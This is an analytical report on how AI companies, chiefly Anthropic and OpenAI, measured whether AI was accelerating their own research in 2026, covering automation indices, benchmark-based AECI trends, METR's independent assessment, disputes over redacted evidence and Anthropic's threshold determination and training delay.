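The records show that OpenAI's researchers have delegated a great deal of work. But an agent-workday measures time, so an agent that spends eight hours repeating the same mistake adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing a training run. If a new model did every task in half the time, the figure would fall by half unless researchers gave it more to do. Spending is a slightly better sign of value, because the company could use the same chips for something else, though an individual researcher has little reason to economise if the employer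 pays.

Success rates help to interpret the volume. OpenAI also found that agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A rise in the success rate may also reflect a change in what staff delegate, since the rate will rise without any change in the model if researchers learn which tasks agents do well and assign more of them. The rate will understate a model's improvement if researchers respond by giving it harder work.

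Activities that staff have cut back or stopped are better evidence that AI is replacing human work. OpenAI's researchers now post less in an internal channel where they used to ask colleagues for technical help, and one team has closed its human-staffed support sessions, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Agents seem to have replaced this technical help, though it is only a small part of a researcher's job.

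OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Those in post-training and safety credited people with all of them. Specialists in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had developed some ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. People may take too much credit for ideas that came out of a long exchange with a model. Even so, these answers are more direct evidence of whether OpenAI could do without its researchers than any count of agent hours.

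### How much code Claude writes

The figure of more than 80% for Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 is consistent with an earlier range of 70% to 90% for the code used in developing future models, quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said only that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged production code. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic also wrote there that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

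People often mistake the share of code written by Claude for a share of staff. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a widely shared post that had misreported 80% of the code as 80% of the engineers.

The figure does not show that people write less code than before, because Anthropic's daily volume of merged code was by then eight times its 2021–2024 level. If Claude wrote 80% of the new total, people wrote the other 20%, which is 1.6 times as much as before. If Claude wrote 90%, people wrote 0.8 times as much as before. Even then, most of Claude's code would be additional, and only a little would replace code that people used to write.

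More code does not necessarily mean better research either. A one-line correction to a training run can be worth more than 10,000 lines of code for a tool that is used only once. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own figures, saying that a rising line count is an imperfect measure of research progress. And if overloaded reviewers check code less carefully, the volume of merged code will rise while its quality falls.

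### From AL0 to AL5

An automation index is meant to cover the whole research process, not just code. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far it thought current AI automated it. Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index, a prototype it published on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

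Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the main levels:

| Level | Role of AI | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | Do everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of a task from a general instruction | Supervise |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

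AL1 and AL2 lie between no involvement and collaboration. If a training run keeps crashing, an engineer at AL3 might tell Claude which logs to read and which fix to try. At AL4, the engineer would ask Claude to find and fix the fault, and would then check the result. At AL5, Claude would notice the crashes and repair the run without being asked.

On this scale, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, also reported that more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

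Anthropic built the index by examining internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and assigning the work to levels. A large company produces too many records for people to sort by hand, and an AI classifier can make several kinds of mistake. It can use only written records. An agent logs every step, while a researcher may redirect a project in an unrecorded conversation, so the records may exaggerate the agent's part. A message such as "Claude fixed the data loader" may also omit the three times its author had to correct Claude. That omission could move a task from "collaborates" to "leads", because the two levels differ mainly in how closely a person directed the work.

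The February figure puts some limit on this error. At least 64% of the work was at "collaborates" in August. If the classifier had mislabelled one in ten collaborative tasks as "leads", about seven points of the 26% would be misclassified work. The same error rate in February would have pushed the "leads" figure well above 1%, unless Claude was collaborating on very little work then. So most of the rise is probably real, provided Anthropic used the same method in both months and staff did not change how they write about Claude.

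It is less clear what the 26% is a percentage of. Measuring by number of tasks, hours or importance could give very different results. If Claude led 26 small repairs and people led one decision about the next training run, that decision would get less than 4% of the weight in a count of tasks.

The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The first forecast continues fairly directly from a rise of about 25 points in six months. The second requires more than a continuation of that rise, because tasks at AL4 still need a supervisor and the index has recorded no work at AL5 from which to extrapolate.

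### Which measures fit which threshold

Anthropic's index is the most relevant of these measures to the company's substitution test. A score of 100% at AL4 would not meet the test, because people would still supervise everything, but 100% at AL5 would come close. Cost would still be in question. Staff surveys about replacing a colleague also address substitution, but an average across employees cannot show whether models could replace all of them at once.

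These measures can help assess whether automation plausibly caused an acceleration in AI progress, which is one of the acceleration test's two conditions. The other condition requires the rate of progress, which none of them gives and which has to be measured from the models themselves.

| Measure | Evidence on substitution | Evidence on acceleration | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
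| Survey on replacing staff | Direct, but a matter of opinion | Slight | The full answers and how the company chose respondents |
| Self-reported gain | Slight | Weak | The same, plus timed work for comparison |
| Randomised trial | Slight | Strong on individual speed | The trial's data, or a repeat of it |
| Agent-workdays and spending | Slight | Weak | Usage logs |
| Share of merged code | Coding only | Weak | The codebase and the rule for crediting AI |
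| Automation index | The most direct | Moderate, as a sign of the cause | The work records and the classifier |

A randomised trial inside an AI company would fill the largest gap in this evidence. The company could delay a new model's internal release for a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare how many useful results each half produced. No one would have to work entirely without AI, the requirement that made METR's design fail. However, the trial would measure only the gain from one model to the next, and a company in a close race might not accept even a few weeks' delay.

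Outsiders can currently check very little of the internal evidence. In its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR saw surveys by team, code counts, agent spending and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of its compute split between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

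Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations permanently and give them about the same access as its own risk teams. Those evaluators could check the automation index by sampling work records at random, interviewing the people who did the work, and assigning the levels again without seeing the classifier's answers.

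## Measuring the pace of progress directly

Researchers test whether a company's AI models are improving faster by combining many benchmark scores into one index and plotting each new model's score against its date. They fit one line to the models before a chosen date and another to the models after it, then divide the second slope by the first. Records of the work AI does inside the company cannot show this change in pace. Identifying the cause of any acceleration is harder than measuring it. METR tried to do both at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

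### How AECI is built

AECI, like the Epoch Capabilities Index from which Anthropic adapted it, joins many benchmarks together, so it can outlast the saturation of any one of them. In the underlying formula, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness k:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A program searches for the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Anthropic uses its own collection of results, including results for its unreleased models, so a model's AECI score can differ from its score on Epoch's index.

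The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. On that scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154. If seven points correspond to a tripling of effective compute, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, one point corresponds to about 17% more effective compute.

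Combining benchmark scores into one number loses some information. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension captures most of the variation in scores, but that there is also a weaker second one, with several Claude models at one end and OpenAI models such as GPT-5 at the other. If a company changed the kind of model it trained, its measured pace of progress could therefore change even if its actual pace had not.

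Saturation makes the index less precise at the top. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2, an error of one percentage point near a score of 50% shifts a model's estimated capability by 0.2 points. Between 97% and 98%, the same error shifts it by about 2 points. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR has the same problem with public models. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

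### From scores to a rate

Anthropic fits its trend only to models that set a new record. Its line through eight such models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, rose about 13.6 points a year. A rate 1.9 times as high would be about 26 points a year. These two rates correspond to scaling up effective compute roughly 8-fold and 58-fold each year.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. A single model that far ahead is weak evidence of a new trend. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the score might be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind other developers on Epoch's index and had caught up. The company might also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep doing. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its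 predecessor, a sign that it was a much larger model.

The size of the jump also depended on the choice of tests. On many good public benchmarks, Mythos Preview was only a month or two ahead of trend, according to pointestimate, in *How good is Mythos?*

A one-off jump can look like a lasting increase in the pace of progress. If a company gains its usual 13.6 points in a year plus a one-off 5.8, its total gain is 19.4 points, 1.4 times the normal amount, although its underlying pace has not changed. Only later models can show whether progress has returned to the old pace.

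### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could draw on those later models. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. Anthropic gave them sample tasks and its internal models' benchmark and AECI scores. They also saw figures for training compute, the history of Anthropic's gains in algorithmic and data efficiency, and forecasts of a future model's results. Headcount figures and records of individual contributions helped them examine the causes.

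The roughly 15 interviews covered many topics but not particularly sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of data for the same reason. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew the most in the company about measuring acceleration, collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. METR therefore depended on Anthropic for some of the analysis as well as the data.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

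METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR's overall judgement, based partly on evidence it could not publish, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most METR staff on the project agreed, but some disagreement remained.

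METR had not expected this result. It explained that ideas get harder to find and much of progress depends on compute, so a marked acceleration would require some other input to grow a great deal. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The conclusion is a little more credible because it went against the assessors' expectations.

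### How the choices change the answer

The 95% interval covers statistical error within one method of analysis. When METR tried other methods, its estimates ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main AECI estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
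| METR's alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae reported. The Indian Express gives their code names as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. They matter more than the change of 0.2 suggests because they continued to improve quickly, which makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a single step up, with the same pace of progress before and after it. thezvi concedes that one could argue this from the public models alone.

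A measure of how fast a company is progressing should include unreleased models, since release dates depend partly on business decisions. But every model should be dated by the same event. Suppose releases normally come three months after training ends. If an analyst dated older models by release and the newest ones by the end of training, a year of progress would appear to have taken nine months, and the new rate would look a third too high.

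Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the estimate that mixes developers the less reliable one. The public data do not show which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether 1.9 or 1.4 is closer to the truth.

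The baseline has a similar effect. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The period METR used for its overall judgement starts a month earlier, so METR compared Anthropic's current pace with a period that was already fast for the field. If Anthropic's progress sped up by as much at that time, its current pace would be almost four times its pace before April 2024.

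The later baseline suits Anthropic's policy better, because the policy refers to the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much. However, METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The baseline also includes some help from AI, because Anthropic's staff already used Claude in 60% of their work by August 2025, and this would hide part of AI's effect.

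A break date also implies that the pace changed at one moment. Epoch AI tested that assumption by comparing a straight line and a line with one bend against several smooth curves, including a quadratic and an exponential. Three of its four capability measures showed an acceleration, but not all at the same time. METR's time horizon began to grow faster in October 2024, six months after Epoch's index did.

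If progress speeds up smoothly, an analyst will find a faster slope after almost any date. For example, if a company's rate rises steadily from 10 points a year to 30 over three years, splitting the data at the end of the second year gives average rates of about 17 before and 27 after. The ratio is 1.6, although nothing special happened at that date. It also understates how much progress has sped up, since the company's current rate is 1.8 times its average for the first two years.

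### Whether the tested tasks stand for research

METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caveat that performance may have improved more slowly on "messy" tasks, which have no clear measure of success. This is a serious possibility because new models did poorly on TASTE, where they had to choose between research proposals. AECI scores could rise by 26 points a year while models' judgement about what to study barely changed.

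The index can also err the other way. METR had seen evidence that growth in AECI sometimes understated the growth in models' real effects. For example, a small rise in reliability that raises the index by only a point or two may allow staff to leave an agent alone overnight, which could greatly change how they work.

### What could have caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Training compute kept growing, but steady growth produces a steady slope, and only an increase in the growth rate could have made the slope steeper. This rules out Todd's suggestion about a one-off increase as an explanation for the whole period. It does not by itself rule out experiment compute as a cause, since extra chips can help researchers test more ideas without making the main training runs larger.

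Several other causes could also explain faster progress. A company that hires many good researchers will probably speed up, though newcomers take time to become useful. Better data might improve one generation of models and then run out. A large discovery, such as a new training method, would tend to produce a jump, after which progress would return to its earlier pace. If AI were the cause, progress should keep accelerating as each new model helps to build the next, and it should accelerate most in the kinds of work where staff use AI most.

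These patterns overlap, and a year of data contains too few models to separate them. Hiring and the use of AI both grew at Anthropic during the same months. The causes also interact, since a new recruit with 16 agents may achieve far more than the same person would have in 2024. No accounting rule can determine how much of that gain is due to the person.

Researchers usually isolate a cause by comparing cases that differ only in that cause. They cannot do this for AI's effect on the pace of progress, because every leading AI company uses AI, and one that stopped using it would fall behind as a result. They can compare Anthropic only with its own past, when its staff, methods and compute were all different, or with competitors that also use AI heavily.

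METR therefore guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called the figure substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the earlier pace, with 0.72 coming from AI and 0.18 from other causes at that share. If AI accounted for only half of the increase, its contribution would be 0.45.

The difference matters for Anthropic's threshold, which also requires progress to be double the rate expected without AI. On METR's central figures, progress without AI would be 1.18 times the old rate, and the actual pace would be 1.6 times that. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, the company would need to progress at almost 2.7 times its historical rate to meet this condition. The calculation assumes that, without AI, the other causes would have kept progress slightly above its old pace. If ideas were becoming harder to find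 and progress would otherwise have slowed, AI's contribution is larger and the condition is easier to meet.

### Starting a speed-up and sustaining it

METR did not think AI had caused most of the original acceleration. It judged that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. The staff surveys are consistent with this. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median twofold productivity gain. By Redwood Research's formula, that would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

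For instance, a new training method might have raised the pace of progress in late 2025, then begun to run out of easy improvements the following spring. If AI assistance became much more useful at about the same time, it could have sustained the acceleration as gains from the method shrank. The scores would show a single continuous acceleration even though it had two causes.

If this is what happened, the 80% applies only to the most recent part of the period. For example, if AI supplied 30% of the increase in the first six months and 80% in the next six, its average share for the year would be 55%. The evidence that AI can sustain a doubled pace would then come from a few months and a handful of models, a weak basis for forecasting that progress will accelerate further.

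METR still saw a significant risk of faster acceleration, because it had found no clear bottleneck. It also heard from researchers about "signs of life", early indications that AI might soon make important contributions to model training on its own. A slope fitted to past models cannot confirm these indications, because they concern a change that has not yet happened.

### Leading and lagging indicators

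A benchmark slope is a lagging indicator. Researchers have to find an improvement, test it and add it to a training run that may last for months before anyone can benchmark the finished model. The models that METR measured in October came from research done earlier in the year, when staff had weaker AI tools. Any contribution the newest internal model makes to research will show up in later models.

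Statistical noise adds to the delay. Suppose Anthropic's progress doubled from 13.6 points a year and the effect reached its models immediately. After three months, its best model would be 3.4 points above the old trend. Epoch's 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so a gap that size could be error in a single score. Anthropic would probably need to wait for several more models to confirm the change.

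Leading indicators include algorithmic efficiency measured in small experiments before a company uses the new methods in a full training run, forecasts for models still in training, and the share of research tasks that agents complete without help. Anthropic's automation index also belongs here, since the share of work that Claude leads could rise well before finished models show the full effect. Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar measurements, although Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that they have no standard method.

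A leading indicator may not be followed by the expected effect. A method that halves the compute needed by a small model may not reduce the compute needed by a large one, and agents may take over a lot of work that was never slowing the research. A company needs both leading indicators and direct measures of progress, with enough history to check how well the indicators have predicted later progress.

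In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR asked the company to report more leading indicators. In September, METR (2026) examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic during the development of Claude Opus 5.5, and whether using the finished model would do so now. The second question is harder to answer with a benchmark slope but more useful for deciding on safeguards. METR tried to answer it by testing the model on five difficult tasks over ten working days, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Brinsa writes that METR found a leading indicator in Anthropic's private August Risk Report that implied an acceleration of 1.97.

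### The dispute over the redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted material. METR's table of missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Many of these are leading indicators, so the public version relies on AECI, a lagging one.

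METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. The redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. This weakens the argument that outsiders can trust the experts who saw everything. Brinsa complained that the public had received "the verdict without the evidence". Thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

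Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he explained them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drove the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was trying to measure.

The argument about a roadmap is strong for descriptions of particular methods. It is weaker for summary figures, such as a ratio of old to new algorithmic progress, from which a competitor would learn that Anthropic had sped up but not how. Even a summary could reveal which stage of training had improved most, and so where to invest, but that risk has to be weighed against the value of letting others check a claim this important. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had both commercial and safety reasons to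 redact, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

Another problem is that METR depends on companies for access. It noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies grant it access again. Such an evaluator might soften its criticism even without explicit pressure. Anthropic also decided what METR could check. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work during one week in July, but METR could not verify the company's compute allocation because Anthropic dropped the planned check.

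A newer arrangement gives evaluators more freedom. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. If Anthropic interprets those exceptions narrowly, the embedded team could publish the kind of estimates that Anthropic removed in November. If some of the evidence would really help competitors, Anthropic could show all of it to a second group of reviewers bound by confidentiality, who could check METR's interpretation.

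## How the decisions were made, and how outsiders judged them

Each company decides for itself whether it has met a threshold. In the year to November 2026, Anthropic first ruled out having met one AI R&D threshold and later declared that it had met another, and OpenAI rated a model High for self-improvement for the first time. METR reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments and agreed both times about the level of risk, but objected to how Anthropic had argued or presented its case.

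### Who has to prove what

At Anthropic, the officer responsible for the policy judged whether Mythos Preview was close to replacing researchers. OpenAI's leadership decides after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind does not name the people who decide.

The standard of proof can matter as much as who applies it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has passed a threshold. It has to introduce the safeguards if it must show that the model is below the threshold, but not if it must show that the model is above it.

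Until February 2026, Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under version 3.4 of its framework, doubt alone is no longer enough to treat a model that way. But Anthropic accepted in its February Risk Report that it would have to make these reports more comprehensive if it became less confident.

OpenAI has been stricter about cyberattacks than about self-improvement. In August 2026 it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, because it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. For self-improvement it has relied more on indicative scores. Astra scored below the indicative threshold for High on the debugging test, but the test had too few bugs to rule out High by itself. OpenAI had other evidence, so its verdict may well have been right.

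Google DeepMind's alert thresholds leave a margin for such doubts, and in February it placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the one for AI R&D.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) to be below AI R&D-4, its old entry-level threshold. It admitted in both system cards that this was becoming harder to establish.

Anthropic dealt with this doubt by doing part of what AI R&D-4 would have required. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, together with its verdict on the threshold. Since Anthropic also had the required security in place, a wrong verdict would have changed little in practice.

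The evidence for the verdict was weaker than Anthropic's summary suggested. The company reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But when first asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, five of them gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question.

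### METR's review of the February report

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR began its official review on 6 March and gave Anthropic two versions on 27 April. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, allowed for corrections METR expected. In both, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this.

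The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same if all of them had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months, which is too high to support a claim of very low risk.

METR also thought the wording might push employees towards reassuring answers. Anthropic opened the survey by saying it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the threshold, and placed the most important question in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. It then followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. Some employees may have misread the question and answered too high or too low, but this procedure could correct only the high answers. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think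 that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had argued mainly against full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously. METR was therefore uncertain whether the absence of full automation was enough to call the risk low. By October, METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, which supports its objection. Anthropic's argument was also odd because the new version of its policy, released in February, the same month as the argument, defined the threshold by the pace of progress.

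Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early proxy for automated research in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, for example a comparison of how well AI performs against experts in each field.

METR accepted the conclusion mostly because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and the public had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field. This is decent evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had months of public use to draw on when it decided in February. The lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about AI research than about biology, because an acceleration of AI research would probably appear first inside a company that had little reason to announce it.

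The main correction concerned the employee who never answered directly. In its original review, METR called it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to make the missing answer clear, and removed the issue from the updated review. METR also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, an option for a chance below 1%, and using leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency.

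Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review, because the two organisations were still testing the process. It did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report, 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. It assessed the company's models as of 15 July and rated the risk from automated research "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

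By now Anthropic was reporting leading indicators, which it wrote pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speedup of 2025, though it believed its models had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared these statements with METR's reading of the unredacted report, according to which Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.

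Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below 2 was accurate, since the figure was 1.97. But readers who knew only this could just as easily have imagined 1.3, which would have been far from the threshold. KSL reported METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. Models can cross such a threshold while the risk is still low, because it is meant to leave time for a response.

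Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. This is consistent with METR's view that a crossing was "plausible", since someone who put the chance at 40% could hold both views. If the estimate of 1.97 was as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 was nearly even. To cross the threshold, Anthropic would also have had to meet the policy's other conditions, including that the trend was likely to bring still greater acceleration.

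In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. In November, METR estimated it at about two times. METR had more recent models to work with by then, so its higher figure does not show that Anthropic's earlier estimates were wrong.

### The November sequence

Anthropic declared its threshold met in a prospectus, the document a company must file with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It filed the first version on 26 October and amended it twice in the next fifteen days.

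| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not identify an acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had designated no current model as exceeding it |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
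| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, because of expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the first amendment, Anthropic also admitted that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened. It warned that AI could speed up model development so much that the company could not develop, test and introduce safety measures in time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported a figure from the amendment that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day from July to September as in 2024. METR found only a doubling in the pace of progress over roughly the same period, so the volume of code is a poor guide to whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

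In the second amendment, Anthropic removed the sentence about not having designated any current model. It based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

The system card of 9 November and the filing of 10 November are compatible because they cover different subjects. In the card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff and had not met the threshold. In the filing, it judged where the company's research as a whole was heading, and its policy allows such a forecast to count.

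The change between 2 and 10 November is harder to explain. Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as met once the company expects a doubling. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that, based on its expectations for future models, it might soon meet the threshold. The step from "may imminently meet" to "have met" therefore need not reflect new progress. Anthropic may have become more confident in its forecast, or it may have decided how to interpret "expect". METR published its assessment between the two amendments, but Anthropic had already seen the full text in order to redact it, so publication would have given the company little new information.

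The forecast was also fairly bold, because METR's central estimates put Anthropic's progress still well short of double the rate expected without AI. Anthropic must therefore have expected much more acceleration, attributed more of its progress to AI, or estimated that progress without AI would have slowed.

Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. METR had seen forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing them. Outsiders could at least check the earlier claim of a factor below 2 against published benchmark trends, but they have no similar way to check this determination.

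Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A prospectus is a strange place to announce the result of a safety policy, although it has some advantages as evidence. False statements in it can bring legal penalties, which gives a company a strong reason to be truthful. But investors may also sue over risks it leaves out, which could have led Anthropic to declare the threshold met sooner than it would have in a Risk Report.

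Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". The determination does not require the company to stop, and it probably does not trigger the outside review of a "highly capable" model, since Anthropic had judged the day before that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish had said that the company's own analysis would follow "in the coming weeks", along with new security and safety measures.

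### A delayed training run and a 14-day wait

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

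Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also said that Anthropic might lengthen its own.

A waiting period directly slows the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. Suppose a new model is ready every 60 days and only the newest one speeds up research. A 14-day wait would stretch each round to 74 days at most and slow the loop by about a fifth. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 50% to 60%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which might be nearly as good. The effect could be larger if the new model were a big improvement,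 which is also when a delay would be most useful.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's original prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay in pretraining. The company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights better. The timing suggests that the delay was not a response to the determination of 10 November, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The 14-day wait was announced after the determination, but Anthropic's policy does not call for one.

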